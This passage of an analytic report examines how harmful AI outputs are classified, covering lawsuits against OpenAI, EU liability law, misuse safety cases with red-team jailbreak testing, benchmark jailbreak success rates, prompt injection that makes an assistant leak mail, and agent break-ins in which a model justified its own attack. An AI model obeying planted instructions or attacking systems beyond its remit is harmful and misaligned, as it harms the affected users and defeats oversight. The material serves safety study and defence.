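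One of the newer claims concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who had been discussing Stoic philosophy with ChatGPT. His family accuses it of generating "dark philosophical statements" and romanticising death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that, by his father's count, "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Any library has books on Stoicism, so if the family is right, the harm came from hearing these ideas repeatedly from something that seemed to know him.

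Other suits involve harm to third parties, as in B. Families from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia filed seven suits over a school shooting in February 2026, alleging negligence and a defective product. Michigan Public (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply in a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which was that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. These arguments are mostly about what the company knew of one dangerous person, whereas the chart cases were about whether the information misled its reader. Monitoring could weaken a developer's legal position if the developer detects such a person and does nothing.

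Some claims involve harm to both the user and others. In one, ChatGPT allegedly encouraged a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause that case.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states also sued OpenAI. Their complaints cover dangerous medical advice, assistance with violence, suicide and the encouragement of delusions, but mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). This approach may avoid much of the argument over whether text can be a defective product, because the statements in dispute are the company's own advertising and assurances. The attorneys general also mention that some safeguards are easy to get round.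 A jailbreak would then be evidence that the company had exaggerated its product's safety, regardless of who carried it out or why.

### Software and psychological injury in the European Union

The European Union has settled by legislation part of what the California court still has to decide. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. Under the new directive, personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. A user in C could therefore claim for a psychiatric illness without any physical injury, but he would still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused his illness.

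However, the directive's preamble says that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. An assistant is software that produces information, so if it states a wrong dose, the developer could argue that the error is content, and the user that it is a malfunction.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar mistake under the old directive in *Krone-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the printed newspaper was not a defective product, because the inaccurate advice was not one of its inherent characteristics. That argument is weaker for an AI assistant, because the software's purpose is to produce answers.

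In B, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim under the directive. A patient injured when an attack shuts down a hospital could rely on this rule, but would first have to establish that the model was defective, and the directive does not specify whether a model is defective if a jailbreak works on it. The hospital itself could not claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons. The directive does not help much with D either, because it covers the destruction or corruption of personal data but not its disclosure, which falls under data protection law.

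## Safety cases and security cases for misuse

A developer has to decide before release whether its safeguards are good enough, and has to keep checking afterwards. Safety engineers justify such a decision in a safety case, and security engineers can do the same in a security case. Both are kinds of *assurance case*. In May 2025 researchers published an example assurance case for a chat assistant that could help people do large-scale harm. It has features of both safety and security cases.

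### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case divides a broad claim, such as "releasing this model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks", into narrower claims that evidence can support. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, and a *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) give the example of a claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take its model offline within seven days. The claim depends on quick detection, a prompt review of the safety case and an emergency shutdown procedure, but also on a less obvious *side-claim* that these steps follow each other without delay. If a week passed between two steps while staff waited for a meeting, the developer would miss the deadline even if each step went as planned.

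The evidence for the shutdown procedure is a successful test. Defeaters can affect this part of the case in different ways:

- a *rebutting* defeater contradicts the claim, for instance a record of a real shutdown that took nine days
- an *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for instance a sign that somebody falsified the test report
- an *undercutting* defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim, for instance because staff who follow the procedure in a drill might not do so under commercial pressure

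The example has seven parts, counting the side-claims, and all of them must hold. If they are independent and each is 95 per cent certain, the chance that all seven hold is 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole example, the developer would have to be about 99.3 per cent sure of each part, and the example is only a fragment of a much larger case. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that sure of judgements about future events. They find the numbers more useful for showing which doubts to deal with first.

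### How a security case differs

Safety cases and security cases have historically belonged to separate fields, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out. They cite a 2017 paper by Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly, who found practical difficulties in moving from one to the other. The wrong drug dose (output A) and the leaked mail (output D) show the main differences:

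| | Safety case for A | Security case for D |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Wrong doses harm no more people than society tolerates | No outsider can make the assistant send out a user's mail |
| Assumptions about people | Users ask ordinary questions and sometimes rely on the answers too much | An attacker writes web pages, adapts to defences and cannot alter the assistant's software |
| Typical evidence | The error rate on a sample of questions | The results of skilled people trying to cause a leak |
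| What can make it out of date | A new model, new users or new medicines | Any change to the system, or a newly discovered attack |

A security case holds only under its assumptions about the attacker. If someone alters the assistant's software, the case for D may still be sound, because it never covered that kind of attacker. Safety engineers revise a safety case throughout a system's life, usually because the system or its use has changed, but a security case can fail while the system and its users stay the same, because somebody has learned how to attack the system.

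### The misuse case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant would be dangerous without safeguards. The safety case's top-level claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a threshold. The developer chooses the threshold and its unit, such as expected deaths or financial damage per year. The aim is to make the risk comparable to that of a less capable model without safeguards.

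The case covers attackers with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. Its top claim rests on four others:

- The assistant could add serious risk only by helping such novices along one known route to harm.
- The developer's tests give a cautious upper limit on the risk for the next month.
- The developer can correct a dangerous deployment within a month.
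- The safeguards will stay in place.

The imagined developer uses refusal training, identity checks, input and output filters, account bans and reports to the police. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay. It retrains the assistant and the filters on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours.

To test these safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that covers every step of the misuse. A red team then tries to get the assistant to answer them. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent.

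Bans would interrupt the testing, so the developer leaves the testers' accounts open and adds a time penalty whenever it would have banned them. A separate team measures how long a banned user needs to get a new account. Experts judge that a novice could use at most three answers a day, but a tester with a reliable jailbreak could get through the entire set of requests before the next daily update. During the test, the developer therefore also retrains after every three successful requests.

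Clymer and colleagues try to make the test overestimate the danger. The testers are better at jailbreaking than most novices, earn more if they succeed, and hold no shares in the company. They may also start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs the answers in a particular order.

### From effort to expected harm

The test measures how much time the safeguards cost an attacker. An *uplift model* converts that time into expected harm. If novices make *a* attempts a year, each success does damage *D*, *f*(*t*) describes how long they persist, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, the yearly risk is

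*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates *R* for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference between them is the uplift:

*U* = *R*(with safeguards) − *R*(no assistant)

Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. Suppose an attacker can make *Q* requests a day to an assistant with no safeguards, so that *r* requests take him *r*/*Q* days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes a further *E*(*r*) days, then

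*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days)

He has the same chance of success but reaches it later, and by then he may have given up.

The figures in this example are invented because the paper doesn't give a full set. Suppose 100 novices try each year. Sixty give up after one month, thirty after three months and ten after a year, for a total of 270 months of effort. Each success does $100 million of damage. The safeguards add two days to every day of an attacker's useful work, so the chance of success grows a third as fast.

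| | Chance of success per month of effort | Expected successes a year | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.2% | 0.54 | $54 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 2.7 | $270 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.33% | 0.9 | $90 million |

The uplift is $216 million without safeguards and $36 million with them. If the developer has set the threshold at $50 million, it can release the safeguarded assistant.

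The result depends heavily on the assumption that the number of attempts is fixed. If the assistant encourages another 100 people a year to try who otherwise would not have, the expected damage with safeguards doubles to $180 million, but the damage without the assistant is still $54 million. The uplift is then $126 million, three and a half times as much as before. The safeguards work exactly as well as they did, so no red-team test would reveal the increase.

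Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say that developers can make all of them cautious. Here that would mean assuming a high number of attempts only in the world with the assistant. They also call the whole analysis a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

### The month after a jailbreak

The hypothetical developer tests before release, keeps testing afterwards, and improves the safeguards or restricts access before the estimated risk passes the threshold. Clymer and colleagues allow a month for this correction, a figure they call arbitrary. To check whether a month is short enough, they simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that makes every safeguard useless.

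The risk rises with a delay because novices still need time to carry out their plans. In the simulation, it took three months to pass the threshold. A developer that needs one month to respond would therefore have about two months to notice the jailbreak.

That margin disappears if attackers work faster. Suppose better tools cut the time each attempt takes to a quarter, while the number of attempts and their chances of success stay the same. The risk would rise four times as fast and pass the threshold after about 23 days. A developer that needed a month to respond would be too late even if it noticed the jailbreak on the first day.

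This is a serious limitation for the attack code (output B), which a computer can run as soon as the AI writes it. Some of the evidence in the misuse case concerns pathogen development, which is slow laboratory work and fits the case's model much better. Clymer and colleagues leave harms that happen quickly as an open question.

The Fable 5 suspension gives some idea of how fast a real developer can respond. Anthropic had a new classifier within 18 days of the government's first call, but it targeted one reported technique, and a universal jailbreak would probably take longer to fix. Withdrawing the model is quicker, if the company is willing. Unlike the reporting scheme in the misuse case, Anthropic's scheme for Fable 5 pays nothing, so anyone who wants money for a jailbreak has a reason to look for a buyer elsewhere.

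### Arguing that the model cannot help enough

A developer can avoid most of this work if its model is too weak to cause serious harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an argument from *inability*, one of four types it describes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says companies' safety frameworks already contain this reasoning, because they test whether a model has certain dangerous capabilities.

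The cyber version that Barrett and colleagues examine rests on the claim that the model would not significantly help attackers with conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. A jailbreak cannot defeat this argument because it does not depend on safeguards working. But attackers might get more out of the model than the testers did, for example by training it further on their own data. For biology, a developer could cite evidence like the laboratory trial with 153 novices, although that trial was too small to rule out a real effect.

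Inability arguments stop working as models improve. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers gave misuse of Codex their lowest likelihood rating, which was essentially an inability argument. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues report that by 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning that their next models might cross important danger thresholds. A developer could hardly use an inability argument for B today if its model had broken into real organisations during tests.

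Google DeepMind plans to use both approaches. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes an inability case for models that do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. For more capable models, the company would argue that its safeguards are sufficient and have a red team look for flaws in that argument. Real attackers may put in much more effort than the red team, so the company would give the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them. It would also keep the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, in case both groups overlook the same things.

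Shah and colleagues say that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research. The uplift model, published a month later, is an attempt to relate the two. Shah and colleagues also note that if other companies do not protect their models, an attacker can switch to one of those. In the uplift model, this would raise the risk that exists without the developer's assistant, and so reduce the assistant's own uplift. The developer could then justify a release more easily at a time when the public was in greater danger.

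Developers may also be able to reduce the damage that a successful attacker does. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives the example of hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. In the uplift model, such hardening lowers *D* or the chance of success, and a jailbreak does not undo it.

### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Researchers justify using safety cases for AI by pointing to the method's record in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, but that justification fails if they leave out the practices behind the record.

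Their main complaint is that AI safety cases concentrate on the finished model at release. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and tests such as firing birds into them are only one part of the evidence. Similarly, a safety case for an AI model should cover what its developer did before and during training. Otherwise it may become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made.

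This criticism only partly applies to the misuse case, because testing continues throughout the assistant's deployment. But the case begins with a finished model that has dangerous abilities. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues mention removing dangerous training data only in an appendix, and doubt that it would work well when the same knowledge has legitimate uses. They also support several important claims only with "expert assessment", including the claim that the test requests represent what attackers would ask. Feakins and colleagues criticise a similar gap in the cyber inability case, where no argument connects a claim to its evidence.

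In their own example, they consider a model that might give out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information. The analysis goes through three steps:

1. The ability comes from training data on relevant topics, and there is too much data to remove it completely.
2. The developer trains the model on human feedback to reduce harmful answers, but this method is imperfect.
3. The developer adds *deliberative alignment*, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

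Some risk remains, and a named *risk owner* decides whether to accept it or reduce it further. The full argument has separate branches for development, deployment and the period after release, with placeholders for a developer's own results.

This is a better record of how the developer tried to remove the hazard than the misuse case is. It is less helpful for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because it does not estimate how long an attacker would need or how soon harm would follow a jailbreak. Feakins and colleagues also suggest that the risk owner might accept more *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as a side effect of training on human feedback. That trade-off could be reasonable in an argument about weapons, but it might make the assistant more dangerous to the distressed user in output C.

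The people who approve a release may not understand the case for it, however good that case is. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that time pressure and AI-written documents make this more likely. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain the argument, challenge it and predict what would change it. For the misuse case, a manager might have to say how the risk estimate would change if someone published a universal jailbreak.

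### Looking for defeaters

Barrett, Fox and colleagues provide a checklist of 19 possible defeaters, grouped into faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, incompleteness and cognitive biases. They wrote it for cyber inability arguments, but several of the questions also expose problems in the misuse case:

| Defeater | Question for the developer | Problem in the misuse case |
|---|---|---|
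| Equivocation | Does each key term keep the same meaning? | "Increase risk above a threshold" could mean the total risk or the increase |
| Unknown users | Have you considered insiders and organised groups? | The case covers only novices with less than $30,000 |
| Interaction between safety cases | Are the assumptions of different cases compatible? | If blocked requests go to a weaker model, as with Fable 5, the developer also has to show that the weaker model is safe |
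| Confirmation bias | Have you looked for evidence against the claim? | The developer chooses the requests, the testers and the experts |

The decision can depend on whether the threshold applies to the total expected damage or to the increase. In the invented example, the total with safeguards is $90 million and the increase is $36 million. With a threshold of $50 million, the developer could release the assistant only if the threshold applies to the increase. The formula for *U* shows that Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues mean the increase, but a reader of the top claim alone might not realise this.

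A developer is badly placed to find such problems because it wants the case to succeed. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend an adversarial process, like prosecution and defence in court, in which members of the team look for weaknesses first, then colleagues from elsewhere in the company, then outsiders. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers had no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

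One defeater they discuss is that developers have an incentive not to shut their models down. They asked 50 copies of a small language model how likely this doubt was to hold up, and got an answer of 67 per cent. This is weak evidence of how companies behave. Stronger evidence comes from June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only after a government order and said that the jailbreak did not justify a recall. The misuse case relies on a developer restricting access based on its own estimate, and in a similar dispute it might decide that the estimate was too cautious.

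### A safety case that contains a security case

The misuse case is a safety case because its top claim is about harm to the world, but its central evidence comes from a security test. One could present that part separately as a security case, claiming that a novice with a given budget needs at least a certain amount of time to get a given number of answers. The truth of this claim would not depend on whether anyone came to harm, and the thing to protect would be the safeguard, as Qi and colleagues recommend.

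A new universal jailbreak would immediately make the security claim false. The top claim could outlast it, because the larger case depends only on the developer noticing a safeguard failure and acting before many attackers can finish what they are doing. In the simulation, the top claim could remain true for three months after the security claim had failed.

"Safety case" is the right name for the document as long as harm takes much longer than the developer's response. When harm is quick, the developer can't respond in time, and the top claim becomes little more than a claim that nobody will get past the safeguards. For attack code that an agent can run within minutes, the document would effectively be a security case, and a developer should not expect it to stay valid for a month.

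This differs from security-informed safety, where engineers add attackers to an existing argument about accidents. Misuse had no earlier argument to revise, because the harm occurs only if somebody intends it. The attackers also share what they learn. The uplift model treats their attempts as independent, but one published jailbreak would help all of them at once, so Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues simulate that event separately.

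### Trying the misuse case on output C

The model's timescale is too long for the self-harm content (output C). The user may come to harm after a single conversation, so a plan to correct the deployment within a month would not help him. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues acknowledge that their case is hard to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm.

The uplift model would still be misleading even if a developer tested the safeguards against longer conversations and promised to react faster. It counts time spent getting past safeguards as protection, because an attacker who has to work harder is more likely to give up. But a distressed user who spends three hours arguing with an assistant may be in more danger at the end than at the beginning, so the model could count time that makes the harm worse as a benefit.

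Red-teaming by professional jailbreakers is also the wrong test here, because it can show that the content is obtainable but not how it affects someone who is thinking about suicide. Some of the safeguards might do harm too. Banning the account could end a conversation in which the assistant was encouraging the user to seek help, and reporting the user to the police may be a poor response to someone who is a danger only to himself.

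An inability argument would not work either, because almost any fluent model can write such content. The developer would need a safety case with a different top claim, perhaps that the assistant does not increase self-harm among its users. The evidence might include clinicians' reviews of long conversations, records of what happened after the assistant suggested a helpline, and comparisons of versions that differ in warmth. Jailbreak tests would be a minor part of the evidence.

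Feakins and colleagues' approach suits this case better because they ask what the developer did during training as well as how well the finished safeguards work. They also observe that AI safety cases often set aside psychological harm to focus on catastrophes, although safety engineers increasingly count some psychological harm as a hazard. A company could therefore have a thorough misuse case for weapons but no comparable argument about its most vulnerable users.

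## Misuse as a category of its own, or as a second axis

Some researchers no longer try to classify every harmful output as either a safety or a security problem. One alternative makes misuse a separate category, alongside accidents and the other ways AI can do harm. Another classifies each output on two axes, the harm it could lead to and the method someone used to get it.

### Misuse beside mistakes and misalignment

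Google DeepMind's researchers use a separate heading. Shah and colleagues divide the ways AI could do severe harm into four areas:

- *misuse*, in which the user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent
- *misalignment*, in which the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent
- *mistakes*, in which the system causes harm without knowing that its outputs would do so
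- *structural risks*, in which harm comes from many people, organisations or AI systems interacting, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it

Getting help from an AI model to attack critical infrastructure is an example of misuse by a hacker. An AI agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line, unaware that the line needed maintenance.

Which defences work in each area depends largely on who, if anyone, has bad intent. Against a hostile user, a developer can vet customers, monitor requests and train the model to refuse. Against a misaligned model, Shah and colleagues would treat the model as an untrusted insider and limit what it can reach. Where nobody has bad intent, they expect ordinary engineering practices, such as testing and staged release, to make severe harm very unlikely.

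This is a good argument for a separate category. The attack code (output B) needs defences that neither a more accurate model nor a better-protected server would provide. The category also fills the gap in the car standards, none of which covers an owner who does harm with an unaltered car. NIST's taxonomy of attacks similarly added misuse enablement to the traditional attacker goals.

The division also helps with the 2026 break-ins, where the intent test had no category for recklessness. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly enough to include an "instinctive" bias the model has learned. Claude Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in whatever way justified its attack, which probably counts as misalignment. Claude Opus 4.7 confused a real company with a fictional one, which looks more like a mistake.

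*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups AI risks under three headings. Malicious use covers fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable answers and loss of control over AI systems. Systemic risks come from widespread use of AI and include effects on jobs and people's autonomy.

| Output | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
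|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong drug dose | Mistake | Malfunction |
| B. Attack code | Misuse | Malicious use |
| C. Self-harm content | Misuse, if one follows the wording | Partly malicious use, partly systemic risk |
| D. Leaked mail | No clear place | Both malicious use and malfunction |

C counts as misuse on a literal reading, because the user deliberately asks for something harmful and the definition does not specify who must be harmed. But Shah and colleagues also describe the misusing user as an adversary, and they base their defences on that assumption. Bengio and colleagues instead discuss companion chatbots that foster dependence in their section on manipulation, which falls under malicious use even though nobody in such a case has to be malicious. They also cover emotional dependence under human autonomy, along with chatbots' answers to questions about suicide. One evaluation they cite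 found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reliably refused the most dangerous questions about suicide but differed on medium-risk ones.

D is hard to classify because someone other than the user gives the harmful instruction. The assistant does not know that it is doing harm, which suggests a mistake, but Shah and colleagues describe mistakes as cases without an adversary. Bengio and colleagues discuss prompt injection both as an attack on AI systems and as a cause of unreliable behaviour.

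Both groups acknowledge these overlaps. Shah and colleagues write that their division "is not a categorization", and Bengio and colleagues describe theirs as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Shah and colleagues also limit themselves to harm on a scale that threatens humanity, so they had no reason to classify C. The overlaps become a problem when a company uses such headings to assign work. If one team handles malicious users and another handles false answers, C may go unassigned.

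If a threat is one type of hazard, as Khlaaf proposes, a new category is unnecessary. Analysts would list "the model writes working attack code" once, with careless, curious and malicious users as possible causes. C would fit easily because the hazard is the same whatever the user's motive.

However, her definition of a threat concerns the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system, which fits D much better than B. Listing B as a hazard also doesn't make its likelihood any easier to estimate. A separate heading at least reminds analysts that they can learn little about attackers from an error rate on ordinary questions. But recording whether someone is trying to cause each hazard could serve as the same reminder.

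### Hazards and attacks as independent axes

The MLCommons benchmark records hazards and attacks separately. Maple and colleagues define a hazard category by the harmful result, such as violent crime, and an attack category by the mechanism used to get it, such as role-play or encoding the request. They call the two dimensions orthogonal because a tester can combine any attack with any hazard. Neither dimension includes the user's motive.

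The test begins with 264 harmful requests, called *seed prompts*, 24 for each of eleven hazards. To find them, the team tried about 12,000 public test prompts on 12 systems and kept only those that at least two systems answered unsafely, which showed that the prompts could produce harmful content. They then favoured prompts that most systems had handled safely, so that there was a safeguard to attack. Two reviewers picked the final set.

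Each of eight models with public weights received every seed prompt in its plain form and again in versions rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. An automated evaluator judged all the answers by the same standard. The *resilience gap* is the share of safe answers to plain prompts minus the share of safe answers under attack:

*RG* = *S*(plain) − *S*(attack)

Since 11.08 per cent of answers to plain prompts were unsafe, 88.92 per cent were safe. Under attack, 18.65 per cent were unsafe and 81.35 per cent safe. The gap is therefore 88.92 − 81.35 = 7.57 percentage points. It varied greatly between hazards, as these six show:

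| Hazard | Unsafe answers to plain prompts | Unsafe answers under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.1 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.2 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.6 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.9 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 2.0 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.6 |

Models almost always refused plain requests about violent crime, so jailbreaks could undo many refusals. For suicide and self-harm, the unsafe rate was already 14 per cent without an attack and rose only to 16 per cent with one. A developer who worked only on resistance to jailbreaks would leave most of that problem in place. A single score for each hazard would hide this difference, which is a strong reason to keep the two axes separate.

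The figures for individual hazards are based on little data. With 24 prompts and eight models, there were only 192 plain answers per hazard, so the 1.56 per cent for violent crimes represents three answers.

Results also vary widely along the attack axis. Role-play and ready-made templates produced unsafe answers 35.7 per cent of the time on average, and requests wrapped in a fixed structure 32.8 per cent. Encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules, and small alterations to the text did so 12.0 to 14.9 per cent of the time. Giving the model an acceptable-looking reason or format for the answer seems to work better than disguising the words.

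### Models that did better under attack

The average gap of 7.57 points across all eight models describes neither the three smallest models nor the other five well. The three smallest averaged about 21 points, so the other five must have averaged roughly zero. Three of the eight, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave a smaller share of unsafe answers under attack than without it.

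Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the negative gaps but could not determine which was right:

- The model recognised the jailbreak technique and refused because of it, whatever the request was.
- The model failed to understand the rewritten request and gave a harmless but useless reply.
- The model gave a harmful answer in an encoded or unusual form, and the evaluator missed it.

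Only the first of these is a defence, and it has a drawback if the model also refuses harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. A model that merely fails to decode a request may become less safe as it becomes more capable. If the evaluator missed harmful answers, the apparent improvement is a measurement error.

Even an accurate gap can mislead on its own. Suppose model X gives unsafe answers to 2 per cent of plain prompts and 6 per cent under attack, while model Y gives them to 30 per cent and 27 per cent. The gap is 4 points for X and −3 for Y, so Y looks more resilient, although it gives unsafe answers under attack more than four times as often as X. A developer could also shrink the gap by making a model less safe on plain prompts. A model that refused everything would have a gap of zero, which is why Maple and colleagues want safety scores read together with capability scores. They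 base their grades on the unsafe rate itself, compared with that of a reference model.

The evaluator's errors also cast doubt on the results. When the team checked it against human judgements, it rated 16.4 per cent of the unsafe answers as safe and 37.9 per cent of the safe answers as unsafe. At the second rate, a perfectly safe model would have scored 37.9 per cent unsafe on the benchmark, about twice the average the team measured under attack. The evaluator's error rates on the benchmark's own answers must therefore have been different, but they are unknown. The team says the absolute rates are not precise and considers the evaluator stable enough only for relative grades.

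### Agents that answer safely and act unsafely

The MLCommons benchmark does not cover AI agents, which can do harm before they give a final answer. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate three measurements in their survey of jailbreaks against agents. *Harmful-prompt safety* concerns plain harmful requests, *jailbreak robustness* concerns requests rewritten to get past safeguards, and *agent-level security* concerns what happens in the agent's planning, memory and use of tools.

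They tested defences on two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with nine jailbreak attacks. Models that refused plain requests well could still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. A defence could also filter out an unsafe final answer while the agent's plans or tool use remained unsafe. In D, for example, the assistant might send the mail and then finish with a polite, accurate summary of the web page. A test that checks only the summary would record a safe response.

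Mia and colleagues judge a defence by how much it adds to the model's own refusals, how much delay it introduces, and how often it causes harmless requests to be refused. Delay matters more for an agent, because a check that slows one answer slightly may run at every step of a long task. They tested models much smaller than the leading ones, so the size of the effects may not carry over, but the distinction between a safe answer and a safe action does not depend on model size.

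They also distinguish an attack's entry point, such as a user's prompt, a retrieved document or the agent's memory, from its objective, such as stealing data. They count a prompt injection as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy. D would qualify if the developer had forbidden the assistant to send private mail to strangers. If the assistant had general permission to send mail and the planted text only redirected it, D would fall outside their survey, although it would expose the same mail.

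### A to D on the grid

The four outputs fit a grid with hazards in the rows and methods of attack in the columns. The remaining cells contain invented cases:

| Hazard | No attack | The user gets past a refusal | An outsider plants an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | **A. Wrong drug dose** | The user talks the assistant out of its refusal to discuss doses, and it states a wrong one | A web page makes the assistant state a wrong dose |
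| Damage to other people's computers | The assistant writes attack code at the first request | **B. Attack code** | A document makes a coding assistant add malicious code to a program |
| Self-harm | The assistant supplies the content at the first request | **C. Self-harm content** | A web page makes the assistant encourage a distressed reader |
| Loss of private mail | The assistant sends mail to the wrong address | An employee talks the assistant into opening a colleague's mailbox | **D. Leaked mail** |

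The grid's rows show what the developer has to prevent, and its columns show what the safeguards have to withstand. This makes it easier to notice cases that are easy to miss under a single label. For example, a developer who classifies wrong doses as a safety problem might never test whether a web page can cause the model to give one.

The MLCommons benchmark covers only part of this grid. It has no column for planted instructions, and it leaves out specialised advice, the category that would include A. Its standard allows full answers to medical questions if the model adds a disclaimer that it is not a professional and may make mistakes. The team saw little point in testing whether a jailbreak could remove the disclaimer, since anyone who uses a jailbreak is already ignoring such warnings. That is reasonable for jailbreaks, but under the same standard a wrong dose with a disclaimer could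 pass the ordinary safety test.

The grid also does not record motive. A criminal and a security tester who use the same wording to get the same code would fall in the same cell, although only the criminal intends an attack. Nor do the cells show how severe the harm would be, how quickly it would follow, or how much the model adds to what the user could find elsewhere. A developer would have to rate each of these separately before deciding which cell to work on first.

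The 2026 break-ins are the hardest to place. They belong in the row for damage to other people's computers, but no outsider planted an instruction and no user got past a refusal, so they fall in the column for no attack, alongside a wrong dose that the model stated by accident. Shah and colleagues' category of misalignment describes the break-ins better, so a developer of agents would need at least one more column, for harm that comes from the model's own aims or recklessness.

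### One channel for every flaw

People who find a problem usually have to choose a label before they can report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 reporting systems and found that some take only vulnerabilities, some only incidents, and others a mixture. OpenAI has one form for harmful content and another for security vulnerabilities. Google's reward programme for security reports sends content violations elsewhere. A jailbreak that affects several companies' models, such as "Inception", which affected eight services, may need a separate report to each company.

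FLARE-AI is an open-source form for reporting any *flaw*. Building on their 2025 proposal, Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects. They give *hazard* and *vulnerability* the same definition, "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident", and add only that safety engineers use the first term and security professionals the second. Sharing a definition suits a reporting form, but it hides the difference in method that makes the labels matter to analysts.

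The form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The first two answers determine which other questions appear. Only six fields are required, and the reporter can send the finished report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once.

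The question about bad intent works surprisingly well for C. It concerns what somebody could do with the flaw, so a reporter can answer yes without accusing the distressed user of anything. For A the answer would probably be no, and for B and D it would be yes. The reporter does not have to decide whether any of the four cases is a safety or a security problem.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe, and had security researchers try early versions of the form on real flaws. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They warn that collecting unrepaired flaws in one place could attract attackers, so FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally. Each recipient still applies its own rules, so CERT/CC and OpenAI could classify the same jailbreak differently.

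## How laws and public bodies draw the line

Legal definitions determine which events developers have to report to public authorities. The main texts are the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and two state laws, one in California and one in New York. They classify the attack code (output B), the self-harm content (output C) and the theft of a model differently.

### The EU code of practice

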